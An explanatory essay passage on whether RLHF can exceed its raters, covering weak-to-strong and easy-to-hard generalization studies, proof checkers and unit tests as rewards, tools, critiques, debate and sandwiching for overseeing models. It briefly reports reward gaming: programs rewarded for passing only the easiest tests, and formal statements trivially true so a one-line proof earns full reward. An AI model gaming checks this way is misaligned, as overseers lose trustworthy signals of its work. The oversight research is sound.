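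Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer, because one expert knew the first fact needed and another knew the second. A model with a billion parameters got 34% of these right, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact. Simple guessing strategies got 20%. A language model could similarly combine a pharmacologist's paper on how the body clears a drug with a kidney specialist's paper on reading a blood test. It would get this ability from its training text, and RLHF would preserve it only if raters didn't penalise the resulting answer.

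### Strong models with weaker teachers

If the starting model already contains more knowledge of a subject than its raters have, training on their labels might teach it which task they have in mind without teaching it their mistakes. The trained model would then not reproduce their opinions exactly, which would challenge the premise that training finds only what raters favour.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI with small models in place of people. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

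PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The supervisor is the small model, the student is the large model trained on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
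|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as science questions and commonsense reasoning | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size |
| Predicting raters' choices between ChatGPT answers | usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The student models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, so a teacher's accuracy does not always cap a learner's. But the method worked worst on reward modelling, the step that RLHF depends on. The correct answers in that task were also human raters' choices, so even full recovery would have meant agreeing with people. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to models that surpass their raters.

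The large models also copied their supervisors' errors. They agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have shared some of its mistakes. When the large model was much bigger than its supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. With unlimited data, ordinary training would make the large model imitate its supervisor perfectly, and it would be no more accurate than the supervisor.

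Burns and colleagues reduced the copying on the language tasks by changing the loss to

(1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_weak(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

CE is the cross-entropy, which measures how far the student's prediction f(x) is from a target. One target is the supervisor's label, f_weak(x). The other, f̂(x), is the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no. A larger α gives the student's own prediction more weight when it disagrees with the supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. It needs a short list of possible labels, and it would reinforce the student's confident predictions whether or not they were correct.

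On reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT answers, without the raters' choices. This added 10 to 20 percentage points to the recovery. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised it to 30–40%, but finding that moment required correct labels.

### Which mistakes a model copies

The size of the gain depends on how easily the student can learn the supervisor's mistakes. In one experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues kept the number of wrong labels the same and changed which ones were wrong. The student ended up far more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on them when the errors came from a simpler classifier that it could reproduce exactly.

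A more extreme test added the supervisor's verdict to each prompt, so the model could simply copy it. Average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and with the modified loss it fell from around 80% to 4.6%.

Human errors may be closer to the kind that models easily copy. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives it a lot of practice at predicting what people believe. The large models in this study had no such practice at predicting small models, which Burns and colleagues warn may have inflated their results. "The usual dose is safe" is also a very simple rule. From a few examples, a model could learn that raters apply it, even if the model has also learned about the kidneys.

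A model can outperform its raters on a specialist task only if two conditions hold. The model must already know the right answer or be able to work it out, and the right answer must be easier for it to learn from the ratings than the raters' mistake. For questions about drugs, published drug labels help with the first condition. The second is hard to check without some correct ratings.

A few correct labels may help a lot, though. On a subset of the language tasks, a simple classifier trained with correct labels on the large model's internal activations was 72% accurate. First training the large model on the weak supervisor's labels raised the classifier's accuracy to 78%, close to the 82% from training the whole model on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had made the right answer easier to extract from the model, even though its own outputs still repeated some of the supervisor's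 errors.

Later theoretical work also shows that the teacher's quality matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the weak teacher and the training objective. The teacher has to be reasonably accurate and well calibrated (its confidence must match how often it is right), and the student shouldn't train on the teacher's labels for too long. For one kind of task, the paper also proves that under certain assumptions the student beats the teacher by at least the amount they disagree. Without those assumptions, disagreement doesn't guarantee improvement, because a student can also disagree with a competent teacher and be wrong.

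In *REALM*, the 2026 method for estimating raters' expertise, the model's own knowledge probably also helped it override bad labels. But one of the simulated raters was usually right, and a group of raters who share a mistaken belief may not include anyone that reliable.

### From easy cases to hard ones

Developers could also collect labels only on cases that raters can judge, and hope that what the model learns carries over to the harder ones. Raters' opinions of the hard cases would then not affect the reward, even if raters would undervalue good answers there.

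Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on school and college science, general knowledge, and arithmetic word problems. They ranked questions by measures such as school grade and number of reasoning steps, trained Llama 2 models on easy or hard ones, and tested them on hard ones. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

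SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

The supervision gap recovered (SGR) is the gain in accuracy on hard questions from training on easy data, as a percentage of the gain from training on hard data. Both gains are measured against the model's accuracy without either kind of training. The SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, but it fell when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, the SGR was 74% after training on eighth-grade examples and 57% after training on third-grade examples.

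As few as ten easy examples in the prompt could be enough, which is far too few to teach college physics. Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has. A high SGR can therefore occur even when training has taught the model little. If a model scores 50% untrained, 54% after hard examples and 53.5% after easy ones, the SGR is 88%, although neither kind of training raised the score by more than 4 points. Some test questions may also have been in the models' pretraining data.

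Hase and colleagues cite evidence that people who have or are studying for doctorates get as many as 40% of some very specialised physics questions wrong. In their simulation, where hard questions were mislabelled twice as often as easy ones, easy questions became the better training data once 10% of them were mislabelled. A developer with unreliable labels on rare drugs might therefore do better to train on reliable labels for common drugs.

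Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried the same idea with a reward model, which is closer to RLHF. They used competition mathematics problems from a collection called MATH, treating difficulty levels 1 to 3 as easy and 4 and 5 as hard. Their reward model learned to judge each step of a solution from easy problems only. The hope was that individual steps in a hard solution are not much harder to check than steps in an easy one. They then used it to train a model with 7 billion parameters:

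| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions at all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Imitating solutions to easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on easy problems with known answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| The same, but on all problems and with the step-by-step reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

The final score of 34.0% beat the previous best result for reinforcement learning with data from all levels, 33.0%. But nearly all of the improvement over imitating easy solutions came from easy problems. The test has 262 hard problems, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% on them means three more solved, and only two of those came from adding hard problems and the reward model. That is too few to show that reinforcement learning transferred any skill from easy problems to hard ones.

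The reward model's results were more convincing when it chose among finished solutions. Its advantage over a majority vote was larger on hard problems than on easy ones. In programming, a reward model trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. This raised the number of interview-level problems solved from 18 to 32 out of 300 (6.0% to 10.7%).

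The results in chess were less encouraging. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy puzzles with correct answers, and the models improved on moderately harder ones. On the hardest puzzles, the models did about as well as before training, or slightly worse.

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that training on easy cases helps with hard ones only when both need the same skill. Practice on other problems helped with the robot-sorting game only when those problems were closely related to it. In legal reward models, general comparisons did little to improve accuracy on Chinese law, but training models to stick to the evidence helped across different areas of law.

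Training on easy cases can also teach a reward model the wrong rule. Suppose raters correctly judge dosing questions, but only about patients with healthy kidneys. The usual dose is always right for these patients, so "prefer the usual dose" fits the raters' choices as well as "match the dose to how fast the body clears the drug". The two rules give different answers only when the kidneys work poorly, and a reward model that learned the simpler rule would still favor the usual dose. To prevent this, the easy set has to include cases where a well-known drug needs a dose adjustment. Someone also has to sort the easy cases from the hard ones, and a question about a patient with poor kidney function looks easy to a rater who doesn't know that it can affect the dose.

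### What remains of the ceiling

Neither raters' own skill nor their accuracy in single comparisons caps the performance of a model trained on their judgements. Silver and Sutton's claim holds in a narrower form, for particular answers. RLHF will tend to keep a model from adopting a better strategy if raters mostly undervalue that strategy in the same way, even after reading the model's explanation, and if the reward model learns to do the same. It usually will, unless the starting model's knowledge, or correct judgements on related cases, points clearly enough in the other direction. Training also has to be strong enough for the mistaken preference to affect what the model does.

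Under these conditions the result can be worse than a ceiling, because training can also remove a right answer that the model already gives.

The word "impenetrable" is too strong for mistakes that someone can correct. If the pharmacists know about the kidneys, a developer who finds those pharmacists and gives their labels enough weight can correct the mistake while still using RLHF. The claim is strongest for facts that no rater knows and nobody could work out from existing knowledge, such as whether a new treatment saves one more patient in a hundred. A model might propose that treatment, and raters might approve of it, but their approval would not indicate whether it works.

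## What tests, outcomes and assisted raters add

A hospital can run a trial to find out whether a new treatment saves one more patient in a hundred. Confined learning excludes trials and every other way of checking an answer against the world, but developers don't have to accept that restriction. They can run a program, check a proof, measure a result in a laboratory, or give raters a search engine and an assistant.

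### What an observation adds to re-reading

Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, give a short argument for why checks like these differ from further thought. Write A* for the right answer, Θ for the model's weights, X for the prompt and R for the model's critique of its own answer. The model produces R from its weights and the prompt alone, so

I(A*; R) ≤ I(A*; (Θ, X))

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one thing contains about another. The critique can't contain more information about the right answer than the weights and prompt did. An observation E, such as a failed test or a measurement, comes from outside the weights and prompt, so the critique and the observation together can contain more.

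Suppose a model's weights and prompt leave eight doses of a drug equally likely to be right. The model can't narrow them down by re-reading its answer, however often it does so. But a blood test showing that the drug has built up too far in the patient rules out the dose the patient received and every larger one.

Li and Shi caution that the inequality limits information, not quality. A model's first attempt often doesn't use all the information the model has, so rereading can still help. In one of their experiments on 15 hard programming tasks, a model solved 10 at first and 13 after criticising its own code without running it. With test results, a model went from 11 to 14, using less than half as many tokens. A human rater can also add information, because the rater may have knowledge that the model lacks, but a rater who only reads the answer adds only what they already believe.

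The main experiment used the same 15 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The table gives the share of tasks solved with different limits on the number of tokens per task:

| Token limit | Longer reasoning | Several attempts, best one chosen by the tests | Revision after seeing test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 62.2% |
| 5,000 | 73.3% | 77.8% | 91.1% |
| 20,000 | 73.3% | 86.7% | 100% |

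Best-of-N sampling chooses among a model's attempts, so it fails when poor coverage means that none of them is right. Revision can produce a program that the model would rarely have written unaided.

The last row overstates the advantage. The gap between 86.7% and 100% is two of the 15 tasks, and longer reasoning also reached 86.7% when Li and Shi divided the tokens differently. The revising model also saw its failures on the tests used to grade it, including the expected outputs, so it had some of the correct answers. On 32 new tasks, the model solved 29 on the first attempt and all 32 after revision.

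An observation helps only if it reveals the defect. When Li and Shi added a linter, which inspects code without running it, the model still solved 13 of the 15 tasks because the bugs appeared only when the code ran. On presentation slides, feedback from a model that looked at screenshots increased the number of layout defects, while feedback from a program that measured each element's position reduced it by 73%. The screenshots cut off anything that ran past the edge of the slide. In a separate check of 15 figures, the screenshot judge rated 14 perfect, but the measuring program found defects in 12. The same program guided and scored the slide revisions, and Li and Shi have not yet tested whether people prefer the results.

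A program that checks for dangerous drug combinations would be no more useful for the dosing question than the linter. Its output would be accurate, but it would miss answer B's mistake, which is about the kidneys.

### Proofs and unit tests as rewards

Li and Shi left the model's weights unchanged and used each observation to revise one answer. Developers can also train on the observation. With a verifiable reward, a program replaces both the rater and the reward model:

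r(x, y) = 1 if answer y passes the check for prompt x, and 0 otherwise

For code, the check usually runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the right ones. For mathematics, the model can write its proof in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted, many of them in a shared library called Mathlib. Neither check gives credit for confident wording or extra length.

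A strict check matters most when right answers are rare. If a share p of the policy's answers are right, and the check accepts all of these plus a share f of the wrong ones, the share of rewarded answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right. If a hurried rater accepts all of those and 30% of the wrong answers, only about 3% of the accepted answers are right. If a stricter check accepts 1% of the wrong answers, about half of the accepted answers are right, and if it accepts one in 10,000, about 99% are. A strict check therefore lets training reinforce right answers even when they are rare, while a lenient rater would mainly reinforce errors.

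Unit tests are less strict than proofs, which cover every case their theorems state. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

The ceiling argument does not apply to proof checking either, because a correct proof is rewarded even if every rater would have dismissed it. The policy must still produce a correct proof sometimes, and the dispute over pass@k is about how much training can improve a policy that almost never does.

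### The mathematics results of 2026

The clearest cases of AI systems outperforming the experts who might rate them come from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents a proof that smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down, with a version in Lean. The proof answers a question that mathematicians had been asking for roughly 90 years and that is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

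People dispute how much of the idea was the system's own. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but if Buckmaster is right, the result is weaker evidence that a system can go beyond what experts knew.

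OpenAI's next release, on October 6, is better evidence on that point because it covers 372 problems. It contains 722 manuscripts with solutions to those problems or progress on them. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from one prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

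About 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, the day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Readers can easily miss a sign error in a long argument, but Lean rejects any proof in which a step doesn't follow.

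On December 4, OpenAI added a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample. The six accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many.

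Experts had worked on many of these problems for decades without solving them, so they could not have supplied the proofs as demonstrations. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a program can check a proof that no expert can follow.

### What is known about the training

OpenAI released ten summaries of its model's reasoning for the October results, along with estimates of the computation, the number of problems attempted and many of the Lean proofs. The announcement does not describe how OpenAI trained the model, so outsiders can't tell from it whether a proof checker supplied rewards during training, or how much pretraining, demonstrations or RLHF contributed to the model's abilities.

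Lean can't have been essential to finding every result, since more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code on release. OpenAI plans to add more formal proofs "as we obtain them", which suggests that the model wrote at least some proofs in ordinary mathematical language first. Checking a finished proof shows that the result is right, however the model was trained. Small experiments with known training methods, such as the one on the robot-sorting game, give better evidence that verifiable rewards can themselves teach a model to solve new problems.

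When a model writes proofs in ordinary language, people have to read them. OpenAI attempted all ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof. After feedback from experts, it thought at least five of its proofs were likely correct, according to dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. OpenAI had been confident about one proof that experts judged wrong, and several others were still under review.

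### Choosing what the checker should check

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. People still have to decide whether that statement is the one they care about. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so this statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. Lean still accepts it as properly written, but nobody could prove it. As a training problem, it would waste effort without rewarding a mistake. The opposite error, accidentally writing conditions that no number can satisfy, does more harm because it makes the theorem trivially true, so a one-line proof earns the full reward.

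For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. According to Xena, OpenAI never presented this code as a proof of the main theorem. But a reader who assumed every Lean file checked its paper's main theorem would be wrong about 13% of the time.

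Experts may have to read a lot of code before they can approve a formal statement. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. In the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement means. Checking a proof can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the blog's author needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to run it.

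Translating proofs into Lean has become much easier. Taylor provides instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own papers. Medicine and law have no equivalent, because nobody can formally state what makes a treatment plan or a contract good, though people can do this for parts of an answer. A pharmacist could write a program that rejects any dose above the published maximum for the patient's kidney function, and it would reject answer B every time. Like a rubric, the program would check only what the pharmacist thought to include. It couldn't determine how far to cut the dose for a patient whose infection might kill them before the drug harms them.

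### Results from a laboratory

Some questions, such as whether a newly designed protein will bind to a chosen target, have a definite answer that nobody can find by reading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 24, 2026) describes laboratory tests of proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2. The tests found evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026).

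Biologists could have judged whether the designs looked sensible, but only the experiment could show which ones worked. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the 11% reflects the combined system, not the language model alone.

A success rate of 11% is high enough to train on. If designs succeed independently, about 61% of groups of eight would contain at least one that binds, so most groups would give GRPO both successes and failures to learn from. Training would then use laboratory results, which the rater never had, in place of the rater's opinion.

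It would also reward only what the laboratory measured. A protein that binds its target may be toxic, break down in the blood or never reach the right tissue. Training on binding alone would not penalize these problems.

### Slow, costly and dangerous outcomes

Reinforcement learning often needs a very large number of attempts. In the robot-sorting experiment, the small model's success rate jumped only after about 450 training steps and 350,000 programs. At a hypothetical $100 per laboratory test, 350,000 tests would cost $35 million, which a leading developer could afford. Slow results are a harder limit. If each step required waiting 90 days to learn which patients survived, 450 steps would take 111 years.

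Some medical outcomes arrive much sooner. A blood test within days could show that answer B's dose was too high. Developers could learn a lot about dosing from such measurements, though a safe drug level doesn't guarantee survival. Using survival as the measure brings back the problems with late outcomes in clinical records, unless doctors assign treatments at random.

Trying out answers on patients is also dangerous because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of equally good answers, so some patients would have to receive worse treatment. Doctors can't ethically give half their patients a dose they believe is harmful just to train a model. They can, however, run randomised trials when experts are uncertain which of two treatments is better. Raters' opinions are least informative in those cases, so trials can supply some of the information raters lack. But trials can compare only a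 few treatments at a time, while a policy in training may try thousands.

In law, an outcome can take years and is hard to interpret. A lawyer files only one version of a brief, so nobody sees how the case would have gone with another. The result also depends on the facts, the opposing lawyers and the judge. A ruling is a person's judgement of the arguments, so training on rulings would teach a model to persuade judges, which a client may want but is not the same as getting the law right. Many disputes end in a private settlement, without a ruling.

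Policy offers even fewer trials. There are about 200 countries, so even if half of them, chosen at random, adopted a tax reform, the experiment would have only as many cases as a small medical study. The earlier example needed about 25,600 patient records to distinguish a one-point rise in survival from no rise. Governments don't choose policies at random, and the effects may take a decade to appear, by which time much else has changed. Small local experiments can answer narrower questions, such as whether a reminder letter increases tax payments, but nobody can train a model by trial and error on constitutions or responses to war.

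Simulations avoid the delay and danger of real-world testing, since a simulated patient can receive a million wrong doses without anyone being harmed. But a simulation contains only what its builders knew to include. If they left out kidney function, the usual dose would work in every run, even though it could harm a real patient with kidney disease.

### Tools for checking facts and code

When developers can't observe outcomes, they still need raters, but they can give those raters help. For example, a rater who doesn't know how the body clears a drug can search for the drug's label. The rater can then use an outside fact to compare the responses, without anyone having to treat a patient.

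In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested tools that help AI raters check answers. Their system first decides which tools suit the two answers being compared. One tool splits an answer into factual statements and checks each by web search. Another runs code, and a third uses code to check calculations. A model then chooses between the answers using the tools' results. If no tool seems useful, the system keeps the original rater's choice.

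For long factual answers, the researchers had a model write two answers to each question and then introduced errors into one. For code, they paired correct solutions to 310 competition problems with incorrect ones by GPT-4. For mathematics, they used 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had got wrong. The table shows how often the raters picked the correct answer:

| Task | Rater and prompt | Without tools | With tools |
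|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5 Turbo, short prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | Detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

The programming result is the most relevant to cases where raters share a mistake. Without tools, the raters chose the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs, depending on the model and prompt. They may have preferred the style of GPT-4's programs to that of the correct ones. Running the programs shifted the majority from the wrong answer to the right one, because it added information that none of the raters had.

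For factual answers, a more detailed prompt gave most of the benefit that tools did. It told the model to write its own answer before comparing the other two, and adding tools to this prompt gained only two points. Three non-experts rated the same pairs without tools and picked the correct answer about 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie. The study did not test whether tools would have helped them.

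Tools did worse on other tasks. On the mathematics problems, accuracy with tools was only about 56%, and the detailed prompt without tools did better than every version with them. On simple programming tasks, where the better raters were already over 97% accurate, tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of the system's mistakes on general tasks. The system had chosen the wrong tool in nine, and in 18 the rater was wrong both with and without tools. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to what newer raters would gain.

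Checking statements one at a time can also miss harmful omissions. Suppose an answer recommends the usual dose and correctly describes how the drug works and what its side effects are, but never mentions the patient's kidneys. Every factual statement could pass, although the advice would harm the patient. Someone has to check for missing information, and a rater who needs help may not know to do so.

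### Critiques written by models

A critique can point out a fact the rater lacks, and checking that a particular fault exists is usually easier than finding it. If a model writes "this drug leaves the body through the kidneys, and the patient's kidneys are failing", a rater can look up the first part and check the second in the patient's record.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out faults in code written by ChatGPT. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. OpenAI's critic models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. This matters for RLHF because those labels had rewarded mistakes.

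The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject a good answer. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. Programmers can confirm a reported bug by running the code, but a non-specialist who reads a false criticism of a dosing plan may have no way to check it and can only choose whether to believe the critic or the model that wrote the plan.

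The argument in *Interaction Scaling* implies that a critique from the same model adds no information about the right answer beyond what the model already has, but it can give the rater information they lacked. The model may have learned the fact about the kidneys and still have written answer B, and a critique can then bring that fact to the rater's attention. If the model never learned the fact, its critique will lack it too.

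### Debate and sandwiching

In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed this as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge could decide questions that neither the judge nor any available rater could answer alone.

Early tests of debate asked judges questions about a passage they could not see. Michael and colleagues used human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without the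 debates, and model judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.

An earlier paper, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022), found that short exchanges of arguments gave people no clear help. In the more successful experiments, debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the passage, which the judge could rely on however persuasive the other side was.

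These judges lacked a text, which is easier to fix than a lack of expertise. Anyone can usually understand a quotation from a story, but may not understand one from a pharmacology paper. A debate over answers A and B would probably go well, since A's defender could quote the drug's label. Neither side could quote the deciding fact if it came from a pharmacist's unwritten experience. And if both models treated the usual dose as safe, neither would mention the kidneys unless the one defending A happened to search for information about them.

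Developers need some way to tell whether such help works before they rely on it. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, chooses a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less reliable than experts. The non-experts try to get good results from the model with whatever help is available, and the experts stay out until the end, when their answers serve as the standard. A natural measure is

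share of the gap closed = (assisted − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

If non-experts score 50% alone and 70% with a model's help, and experts score 90%, the help closes half the gap. But if the model scores 75% by itself, the non-experts are making its answers worse.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered specialist exam questions, and questions about long passages under a time limit, while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than they had without it, and better than the assistant did alone. This suggests that people can sometimes get better answers from a model than it gives on its own, even without training in the subject. But the questions were multiple choice, so the right answer was always among the options, and a rater judging a free-form treatment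 plan has no such list.

Sandwiching also works only where experts already agree on the answer. On the question about boundaries in mental health advice, the three psychiatrists would not have agreed on a standard to measure against. Where experts do agree, sandwiching can show that a method helps non-experts catch known mistakes, but not that it would catch a mistake the experts share.

### Looking facts up when answering

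Developers can also give the facts to the model instead of the rater. In retrieval, a system searches a collection of documents when a user asks a question and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The model doesn't need to have memorised the drug's label, and it can use an updated label without further training.

Retrieval is often the easiest way to supply a missing fact, but it works only if somebody wrote the fact down, the search finds it and the model applies it correctly. A model that overlooks a possible kidney problem may search for, and find, only the usual dose. Raters who prefer quick, confident answers will teach the model through RLHF to search less carefully.

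### What each addition removes and leaves

| Addition | Limit it removes | Limit it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Raters no longer have to judge whether code works | Code can fail on inputs that nobody tested |
| Proof checker | Training can reward proofs that no rater could find or follow | Experts must write the right statement, and most professional work has none |
| Laboratory measurement | Rewards can reflect facts that nobody knew beforehand | The policy learns only about the property measured |
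| Outcomes in use | A shared belief about what works can meet contrary evidence | Results can be late, few, ambiguous or too dangerous to seek |
| Fact and code tools for raters | Raters can detect false statements and faulty code without specialist knowledge | Tools can miss omissions, and unwritten knowledge is out of reach |
| Model-written critiques | Raters don't have to find every fault themselves | Critics can invent faults or share the policy's gaps |
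| Debate | A judge can hear the case against a persuasive wrong answer | The judge must understand the evidence, and one side must know it |
| Retrieval | The model can use written facts that its weights lack | The model must search for the right thing and apply it to the case |
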